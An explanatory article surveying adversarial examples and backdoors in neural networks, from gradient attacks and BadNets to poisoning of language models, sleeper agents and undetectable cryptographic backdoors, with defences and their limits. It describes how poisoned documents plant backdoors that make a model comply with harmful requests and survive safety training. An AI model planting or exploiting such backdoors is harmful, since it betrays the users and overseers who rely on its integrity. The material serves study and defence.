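# Adversarial Examples and Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks: Why Both Are Hard to Detect and Repair

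## What are adversarial examples and backdoors?

Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways an attacker can make a deep neural network fail when they want it to, while it still handles ordinary inputs correctly. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, that somebody has changed, usually slightly, so that the network gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. A backdoor is a rule planted in the network itself that makes it misbehave on inputs with a trigger (a sticker, a phrase or some other condition) and behave normally on all others. An attacker can craft an adversarial example just by having a way to feed inputs to a finished model, but has to take part in making or altering the model to plant a backdoor.

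Attacks on learning systems predate deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers were rewording messages to get past statistical filters. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and the earliest demonstrations of backdoors in such networks date from 2017.

### Weights, loss and training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of pixel values, x, and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The classifier computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so layer i computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The weights and biases are adjustable and together make up the network's parameters, θ,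 which people often just call "the weights". The small handwritten-digit classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) has four such layers and roughly 280,000 parameters.

These numbers are normally learned from examples with known labels rather than set by hand. The trainer scores the network with a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, so 90% on the right class gives a loss of about 0.1 and 1% gives about 4.6. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches of examples many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers that does well on held-out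 test examples, but no step of the procedure produces an explanation of how it does so.

### The gradient attack

The same machinery also runs the other way. Hold the weights fixed, treat the pixels as the adjustable part, and climb the loss instead of descending it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

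max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ in S.

S is the perturbation budget, the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to each pixel to at most ε, such as 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If a δ in S makes the prediction wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example. If the loss stays low even for the worst δ in S, no permitted change can fool the network at x. The budget only roughly captures which changes look the same to a person, but it makes the problem exact.

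The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A change about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the classification by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. They explain this as the sum of many small effects. If a unit in the network has n incoming weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's total by εmn. Each pixel contributes very little, but an image has many pixels, and their contributions all add up in the same direction.

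Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 3. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, the first step raises its brightness to 123. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the altered image, because its sign may have changed. If it is still positive, the second step raises the brightness to 126. A third step in the same direction would raise it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Each step updates all the pixels at once.

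This may not find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The same formula also gives a defence, adversarial training, in which the trainer runs the attack during training and fits the network to the resulting examples.

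### From pixels to prompts

Text is discrete, so a character can't be changed by a small amount. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the gradient to rank character swaps. A character-level classifier receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, so the gradient contains an entry for every character that could have stood in that place. The entry for a candidate character minus the entry for the present one estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network therefore scores every possible swap.

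In their best-known example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. The limit on the attack is now the number of edits. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of items. The median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two percentage points. Replacing whole words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct answer. When each swap had to preserve the meaning, the researchers could produce only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly.

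The definition is even looser for prompts to a chat model. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss the case of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Limiting the size of the change has little point here, since a recipe for explosives is harmful however the prompt is worded. The loss is also unclear, because "harmful" has no formula. Attackers who want something to optimise use proxies, such as the probability that the reply opens with an offer to help, and must search a practically endless set of discrete strings. Rando and colleagues judge that people still found better attacks by hand than automated methods did. The maximisation therefore fits images well but applies to prompts only by analogy, and they call the problem largely unsolved even for images.

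### BadNets

Gu and colleagues consider a user who outsources training because it is expensive. The user sends the data and the network's architecture to a contractor, gets weights back, and accepts them if their accuracy on held-out examples is high enough. A dishonest contractor has to pass that test while making the network give wrong outputs on inputs with the trigger. The user specified the architecture and would notice a separate trigger detector, so the contractor has to build the backdoor into the weights.

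Their method was data poisoning, which means planting behaviour by tampering with the training data. Pick some training images at random. Make a copy of each with a small mark in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel or a little pattern of them. Give the copies the label the attacker wants (5, say, for every marked 1), add them to the training set, and train as usual. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the outcome as one minimisation over two sums:

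min over θ of [ Σ L(θ, clean image, true label) + Σ L(θ, marked image, attacker's label) ].

The training algorithm is unchanged. Marked and unmarked 1s differ only in the mark, so weights that fit both sums must make the network's output depend on the mark.

Two numbers measure the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from the success rate, because classifying them correctly would count as a success for the attack. Neither number means much alone. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model that gave the attacker's output on every input would have a perfect success rate.

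The attack worked almost perfectly on digits. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest network's, and at most 0.09% of marked images escaped the attacker's label. The attack was less effective on road signs. With a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the sticker, the networks labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. These averages concealed a larger drop in the bomb version, where accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected that network. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it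 a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Later attacks made poisoned images harder to spot. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe triggers made of faint noise spread over the image, and "clean-label" attacks in which every poisoned image keeps its true label, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong.

### How much poison does it take?

Gu and colleagues reported successful backdoor attacks when marked images made up 10% of the training set. An attacker could not supply that share of the data for a language model trained on a large part of the public web, and even the 0.1% that later work assumed would be an enormous amount of text. If the required share stayed fixed, larger models would be safer because they train on more data.

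Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that such models process). The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable text is, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text.

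A set of 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while 100 were too few. The number needed did not grow with model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor there made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

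This makes the attack much more practical than percentages suggested, since an attacker could create 250 web pages in an afternoon. But gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure during training, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. The claim that the number stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The "sleeper agents" that Anthropic built in 2024 did keep their backdoors through safety training, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining.

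### Other ways in

Poisoned data is the most studied route, and a defender who thinks only of data will miss the rest.

Training begins with random numbers, used to set the starting weights among other things, and an attacker can tamper with these numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. In some of the paper's constructions, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It keeps a backdoor key, which is secret information that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

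An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In a mild version of this, Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. They assumed a user would download the network and retrain its last layers on Swedish signs. Without the edit, the retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on stickered ones. With it, the scores were 68.3% and 45.1%, so the edit strengthened the backdoor but lowered accuracy on clean signs.

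Attackers can also insert a backdoor through the training code. Most developers build on public frameworks, which depend on third-party packages that few people audit. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) judge that this route requires the least of the attacker, who doesn't need access to the victim's data or architecture, and could reach the most victims. They also list collaborative training, where one dishonest participant can corrupt a shared model, and tampering with a model after deployment.

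The route decides which defences have any chance. Scrubbing the training set does nothing about doctored randomness or an edited weight file.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, while someone with white-box access can see its full architecture and weights. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient attack directly. An attacker with black-box access must search for a working input through repeated queries, or craft one on a different model and hope that it transfers, as adversarial examples often do. Papers on backdoors differ in whose access these terms describe. Goldwasser and colleagues use both for the person looking for the backdoor, while other writers often mean the attacker.

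In its looser sense, "black box" means that people cannot infer a network's behaviour from its weights, even when they can see all of them. Gao and colleagues use it this way when they blame the "black-box nature" of deep learning for its weaknesses. "Opaque" is a better word for this, because a model whose weights anyone can download offers white-box access but is still opaque. The trigger neurons in the road-sign network are an example. Gu and colleagues found them by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the sticker, which is easy for someone who already has the sticker. The user who received the weights did not have the sticker, so they could not make that comparison.

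### Four defensive tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can refer to several tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for another. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei et al., 2023) classifies defences by their inputs and outputs, which helps distinguish these tasks.

Flagging an input happens while the model is in use, when the defender must decide whether someone has tampered with a query. Flagging a model happens before deployment, when the defender must decide whether a trained network contains a backdoor, perhaps with the help of a small set of clean data. Recovering the trigger means finding what activates the backdoor, often by trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that has the same effect as a planted trigger. Repairing the model means removing the faulty behavior while keeping the model accurate on its intended task.

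Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. A filter that catches triggered inputs does not remove the backdoor from the model. Some repair methods can be applied to any model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Recovery can also be partial, and Kaneko distinguishes eliciting a single working trigger from reconstructing the rule that determines what counts as one. If the rule is "contains this odd word", there is only one trigger to find, but if it is "written in this style", the attacker can produce a new trigger each time the defender blocks one.

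The list is shorter for adversarial examples. The survey by Wu and colleagues includes methods for building and training more robust networks and for detecting or cleaning altered inputs, but the methods it lists for inspecting finished models look only for backdoors. A test for whether a model has adversarial examples would be positive for practically every network in use.

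## Is a backdoor just an adversarial example that someone planted?

At the moment of attack, the two can be impossible to tell apart, because in both cases a network receives an altered input and gives a wrong output. Goldwasser and colleagues build this overlap into their definition. If the holder of a backdoor key changes a correctly classified loan application into a nearby one that the classifier gets wrong, the changed application is also an adversarial example for the original. The attacks differ mostly in what happened before that moment and in who else could repeat them.

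| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, on a finished model | While others build or deliver the model, and usually again when presenting the trigger |
| Access needed | Queries to the model, sight of its weights, or a similar model to practise on | A hand in the data, code, random numbers or weights |
| Change to the input | Usually computed afresh for each input | Usually fixed in advance |
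| Who can exploit it | Anyone able to run the search | Whoever knows the trigger or holds the key |
| Whose fault it is | Nobody's in particular, since ordinary training produces the weakness | The person who planted it |

Having the trigger ready in advance is a practical advantage. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who optimises a change for each input may have to query the model many times, which is often too slow for an attack in real time. If a road-sign network has a backdoor triggered by a yellow Post-it, the attacker only has to stick one on a sign. But the attacker must first get into the model's supply chain, and the further they get, the less the defender can do. A user who trains on somebody else's dataset can still clean the data and change the training, while one who queries somebody else's model over the internet can only filter the inputs.

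Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a neater formulation. On their account an adversarial example is a kind of backdoor trigger, but the adversarial attacker has to find a similar input, while the backdoor attacker has to find a model with similar outputs. Write f for the original classifier. The adversarial attacker starts with f and an input x, and looks for an input x′ such that

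distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The backdoor attacker starts with f and a trigger input x*, and looks for a classifier f* such that

P( f*(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*),

where the probability is over ordinary inputs. Both attackers have a budget ε, but they spend it on different things. With ε = 0.001, the backdoored model may disagree with the original on one ordinary input in a thousand. Nothing in the second condition limits how x* looks. Most backdoor attackers choose small triggers anyway, because a small sticker attracts less attention, but a defender who counts on that is counting on the attacker's taste.

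### Fixed patterns that fool unmodified models

A single sticker that works on every image isn't good evidence of a backdoor, because adversarial examples don't always have to be computed one image at a time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for one pattern v that changes a classifier's answer on most natural images. They required the size of v to stay below a limit ξ and the share of images whose label changes to be at least 1 − δ.

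Their algorithm builds up v as it goes through a set of images. If adding the current v to an image already changes its label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the classifier's boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the limit. It makes several passes through the set, until v fools enough of the images.

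The search produced one pattern for each of six networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Each pattern changed its network's labels for between 78% and 94% of 50,000 unseen photographs, without changing any pixel by more than 10 brightness steps. The search used 10,000 images, but a pattern built from only 500, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen photographs. The patterns also worked across networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than half the images.

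These patterns still differ from a typical backdoor because the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives. The model tended to assign the altered images to a few "dominant" labels, which the researchers had not picked. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so moving an image in almost any direction is likely to land it in one of them.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, closed that gap by giving up on subtlety. Their patch replaces part of the image outright, and they optimised it so that the classifier would report a chosen class wherever the patch appeared. If A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, they looked for the p that maximises the average of

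log P( target class | A(p, x, l, t) )

over many images, locations and transformations. Because the average covers so many backgrounds, the patch can't depend on any of them. In their demonstration, a network called VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the answer became "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. Brown and colleagues think this is because a classifier that must give one label to a whole scene learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than anything real.

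An attacker could put such a patch on the internet for strangers to print. The patch is fixed, has a chosen target, and works on scenes its designer never saw, so in use it does everything the yellow Post-it does, even though nobody has tampered with the network. However, it needs to be larger to work reliably on a network its designer could not inspect. When Brown and colleagues tried theirs on a commercial phone app, it had an effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

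An ordinary pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch, but the attacker has to change the model as well as the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call this "a strictly inferior threat model" and criticize most of the backdoor literature for not taking the problem seriously. In their view, a backdoor is worth planting only if it does something that a patch cannot.

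Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe three such things, which they achieved by tampering with the code that computes the loss during training. First, the trigger can be as small as a single pixel, as it was in an ImageNet classifier they backdoored. Second, the trigger can switch the network to a different task. One of their models counted the faces in a photograph, as its owner intended, but identified particular people when the trigger was present. Other researchers had made adversarial examples that switch a network to another task, but the added pattern covered nearly 90% of the image. Third, the attacker may not need to change the input at all. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a sentiment classifier to rate every film review containing a certain name as positive, so ordinary reviewers who mention the name set off the backdoor.

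That last case differs most clearly from adversarial examples, since there is no altered input to find. It also fits Christiano and colleagues' formulation better than the sticker example does, because the review is ordinary and all the attacker's work went into the model.

### What a secret key adds

Goldwasser and colleagues claim that their own backdoors differ in kind from the adversarial examples that arise naturally in training. They give four reasons.

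Nobody yet has a training algorithm that guarantees a photograph classifier with no adversarial examples. Even if one existed, a dishonest trainer could return a classifier that looks just like the algorithm's output but misclassifies a close neighbour of every input. It would also not be enough for the bank to verify cryptographically that the outside firm had trained the model as agreed, because the firm could still have doctored the random numbers. Both arguments show that a guarantee about a training method gives little assurance about a model that somebody else trained, and no natural adversarial example could show that.

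The other two reasons concern the attack itself. Anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, but exploiting the backdoor takes a key that only the trainer and their friends have. The key holder also needs to change the input much less. In d dimensions, Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed at about √d for a natural adversarial example and about d^ε with the key, where ε can be any small positive number. Take an input with 10,000 numbers, such as a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, and let ε be 0.25. Then √d is 100 and d^0.25 is 10. Changing every one of the 10,000 numbers by 1 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 100, while changing just ten of them by about 3.2 each moves it a distance of 10. The gap widens as inputs grow, and at a million dimensions, with the same ε, the figures are 1,000 and about 32.

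This comparison is only rough. The √d comes from a theorem in high-dimensional geometry, which says that a random point very probably lies within roughly that distance of any non-trivial classifier's boundary. It is therefore an upper bound on how far an attacker has to move an input, and a particular network's boundary may be much closer. Both figures also leave out constant factors, which could matter a good deal at 10,000 dimensions.

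Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more damaging objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed what an outsider, an attacker without the key, could do. To measure this, they define a backdoor's strength as the best result any efficient outsider can reach divided by the worst result the key holder ever gets. They study a mirror-image attack, in which very different inputs produce almost the same output, so a smaller distance between the two outputs is a better result. If an outsider can get no closer than 10 and the key holder always gets within 2, the strength is 5. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives no advantage.

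One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions hides the key in the random features of a one-layer network. Its strength is below one, so someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. If the bank's loan classifier were of this type, applicants could work out how to alter their applications without paying the firm.

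The objection does not affect the proof that nobody can efficiently tell the doctored network from a clean one. But for this construction, it greatly weakens the claims about secrecy and size. The key was hard to keep secret anyway, because the key holder activates this backdoor by adding the key to the input. Anyone who obtains one application both with and without the key can subtract one version from the other to recover the key and reuse it.

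Another of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions uses digital signatures to make the backdoor harder to exploit without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model departs from the original, and seeing examples of inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help. The key therefore gives its holder an ability that others lack, whereas a determined stranger can find an adversarial example. Calling this backdoor a planted adversarial example would miss that difference.

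### Both attacks exploit features

Most backdoors studied in experiments do not use cryptography, and these may share a cause with adversarial examples as well as resembling them at the moment of attack. One influential view is that both attacks work because networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would recognise it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise from features that are useful but not robust. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the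 worst permitted change to every input. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.3 on dogs (y = +1) and −0.3 on cats (y = −1), giving it a score of 0.3. If an invisible change can shift the texture's value by 0.5, its worst-case score is −0.2, and it now tends to point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the texture for its score of 0.3 without taking the worst case into account.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in photographs. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to the new class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog but might now be labelled "cat", so the dataset would look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this dataset classified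 ordinary photographs well when tested against their true labels.

The adversarial change was the only thing connecting the dog picture to the label "cat", so it must contain something that also occurs in real pictures of cats. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

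They claim that useful but fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training actively discourages their use, but not that every adversarial example exploits such features. The researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to real images, so those do look like plain bugs.

The same argument applies to poisoned data. The bright pixel that Gu and colleagues added to their digits predicted the attacker's label very well, so a network that learned to use it was minimising its loss as intended. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the remaining difference in terms of effort. An adversarial attacker has to analyse a model to find a feature that produces the label they want, while a backdoor attacker can add one to the model.

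Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that if a trigger is just another feature in the training data, nobody can tell it from the natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left every label unchanged. A network trained on this poisoned dataset tended to answer "cat" whenever somebody added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet each poisoned picture is a correctly labelled picture of a cat wearing a hat, so it is hard to say what rule would exclude these pictures but keep the other unusual ones in such a large collection.

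An attacker may not need the hats. With the standard ImageNet data, pasting a tennis ball into a picture is enough to make a network answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals and objects makes networks more likely to answer "deer".

Backdoors can be found, but every method for finding them relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations, and an attacker who knows this can make them blend in with clean ones. Some assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but a correctly labelled photo of a cat in a hat may well improve it. More cautious methods assume that features shared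 by many examples are enough to classify well, and can then guarantee that a few poisoned examples do no harm. However, these methods can't use patterns that appear in only a few images, and ignoring those patterns reduces accuracy too much on real photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they consider networks trained on random subsets of the data. For a given feature, g(k) is the networks' average performance on examples with that feature when k of the training examples had it. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), or how much one more example helps. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each new picture improves performance on that breed a lot, while "grass" is a weak one. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images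 and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the modified training set.

The argument for the assumption is that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first. The defender therefore judges a feature by how dangerous it is, regardless of who put it there. The method needs the training data, so it doesn't help a user who has received only the model's weights.

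### Triggers that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines how common weaknesses like the tennis ball are. The researchers took 20 kinds of backdoor from the literature and searched for natural counterparts, which they call "natural backdoors", in 56 models that they had downloaded from the internet and had no reason to suspect. Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability doesn't consider where the weakness came from. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some single transformation, applied to most inputs of a class, makes it give a chosen wrong answer without changing how a person would label the input.

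Their search starts from a template for the transformation, such as a patch with an adjustable shape and colours, and uses the gradient of a two-part loss to adjust it. One part falls as the chosen wrong answer becomes more likely, and the other rises steeply as the change approaches a size limit. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model.

One natural trigger was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. It made a clean VGG16 network give the target answer on 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a sentiment classifier, the single word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of test reviews. The researchers also invented a type of trigger that no earlier planted backdoor had used, a change to an image's high frequencies that looks a little like raindrops. On 20 clean models, it succeeded on 89% of inputs on average. The researchers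 attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data and partly to the architecture and training procedure, which fits the feature view.

The name "natural backdoor" is debatable. If a backdoor must be planted, many natural backdoors are adversarial patches and universal perturbations that Tao and colleagues found with tools from backdoor research. They argue that universal perturbations are a narrower idea because they have no chosen target and must be nearly invisible. That is true of the version by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but Brown and colleagues' patches have a target and are easy to see.

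Natural triggers make models harder to inspect, because a small working trigger doesn't in general prove that anyone planted it. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches a suspect model for patterns that make it predict each class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that this amounts to generating adversarial patches and treating the small ones as planted triggers, since every model has large ones. But natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. Tao and colleagues show a natural trigger that covers 0.9% of the image beside a planted one that covers 4.6%. The comparison is loose, because the two triggers belong to different models and an attacker can make a planted trigger any size. A one-pixel planted trigger would still stand out against the natural one, which is 22 by 22 pixels.

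Existing scanners found at most 65 of the natural triggers. The low count is unsurprising, because these scanners were built to catch planted triggers and covered fewer kinds of transformation than Tao and colleagues' own detectors. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the user wants to know. Someone deciding whether to sue a contractor needs to know whether the trigger was planted, while someone deciding whether to put the network in a car mostly needs to know whether the trigger works.

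### Amplifying a direction the network already has

If trained networks are full of natural triggers, an attacker could strengthen one so that very little about the model looks foreign. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They work near the end of an image classifier, where the network has reduced each picture to a list of several hundred numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. A network that can tell deer from horses has to put them in different regions of that space, so some direction leads from one to the other.

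To find the direction, the attacker collects these points for a source class and a target class, fits a linear classifier to separate them, and takes the direction perpendicular to the dividing surface. The attacker keeps only its largest components, sets the rest to zero, and uses the result as a secret key, ν. The attacker then transforms the weights of one layer so that their variance along ν rises by an amount θ. This step copies a design that Goldwasser and colleagues used for a much simpler network, although they chose the direction at random. Next, the attacker merges the layer into the output layer so the architecture looks unchanged. The attacker then uses up to 500 source-class images to optimise a faint pattern that, when added to an image, moves its point along ν and over the boundary.

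Eggen and colleagues tested the attack on two common architectures, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Across 16 combinations of network and class pair, the trigger made the networks classify between 85% and 100% of source images as the target class.

They also tried the same trigger on each network before altering its weights, which few backdoor experiments do. Its success rate on these clean networks ranged from 0% to 96%. Planting the backdoor helped most in a Vision Transformer that classified blood cells, where it raised success from 0% to 89%. In nine of the 16 combinations, though, the trigger already fooled the clean network more than half the time. In five of those nine, planting the backdoor added no more than 11 percentage points, so the backdoor was very nearly an adversarial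 example that already existed.

The loss in clean accuracy was also uneven. The paper's abstract calls it negligible, and for the Vision Transformer it never exceeded three percentage points. But ResNet18 lost up to nine, falling from 93% to 84% on one pair of tissue classes. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected that network.

Eggen and colleagues then tried seven defences. Five alter the model by pruning its neurons, retraining it briefly on clean data, doing both, clipping extreme weights or adding noise to the weights. The other two, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations. Pruning, clipping and adding noise, each limited to about a 5% loss in clean accuracy, often left the attack nearly as effective as before. The researchers conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without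 making the model unusable.

Some of their figures allow a milder reading. For one pair of tissue classes in ResNet18, clipping cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the same trigger on the clean network. For a pair of blood cell types, clipping cut the rate from 90% to 54% and noise cut it to 55%, compared with 49% on the clean network. In these cases the defence seems to have removed most of what the attacker added. The remaining effect was mainly the adversarial example, which a method for removing backdoors could hardly be expected to fix.

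Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can distinguish the altered weights from honestly trained ones, but they have no proof. Goldwasser and colleagues could prove their version because the clean weights were random numbers from a known distribution and the key was a random direction. In a trained network, nobody knows the distribution of the weights, and a defender can estimate the key by fitting the same kind of linear classifier that the attacker used. Eggen and colleagues also assume that the defender can't train a clean network for comparison and that θ is small enough, but they can't yet give a range for θ.

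Their main argument for it is that ordinary training also leaves weights with unusually high variance in some directions, because that is partly how a network stores what it has learned. A defender who finds such a direction in the weights faces the same problem that Khaddaj and colleagues described for hats.

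## Why do testing and inspecting a network often miss both?

The bank that Goldwasser and colleagues describe can check the loan classifier it gets back from the outside firm by running it on a sample of applications that the firm never saw and counting the mistakes. This is the usual check, and it is easy to run and hard for a dishonest firm to cheat. But it measures the classifier's average performance, and both attacks use inputs that a sample of ordinary applications almost never contains.

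### Average case and worst case

Suppose the bank tests the classifier on 10,000 applications and it gets every one right. The bank can be 95% confident that the error rate on applications of this kind is below about 3 in 10,000. That is good evidence about next month's customers, but almost no evidence about an application whose last digits someone has chosen on purpose. Real classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. If this one were 95% accurate, it would make about 500 in the sample, and a misclassified application containing the trigger would look like another ordinary mistake.

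For adversarial examples, the difference between average and worst case is easy to write down. If f is the classifier and S is the perturbation budget, then

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y ),

robust accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S ),

where both probabilities are over ordinary inputs x with true labels y. If every ordinary input has just one bad neighbour within the budget, clean accuracy can be 100% while robust accuracy is 0%.

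*Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested that adversarial examples might be distributed like the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet every real number has rationals arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial inputs could be too improbable to turn up in a test set and still lie close to nearly every image in it. The paper offered this only as a possible explanation and left open how common such inputs are.

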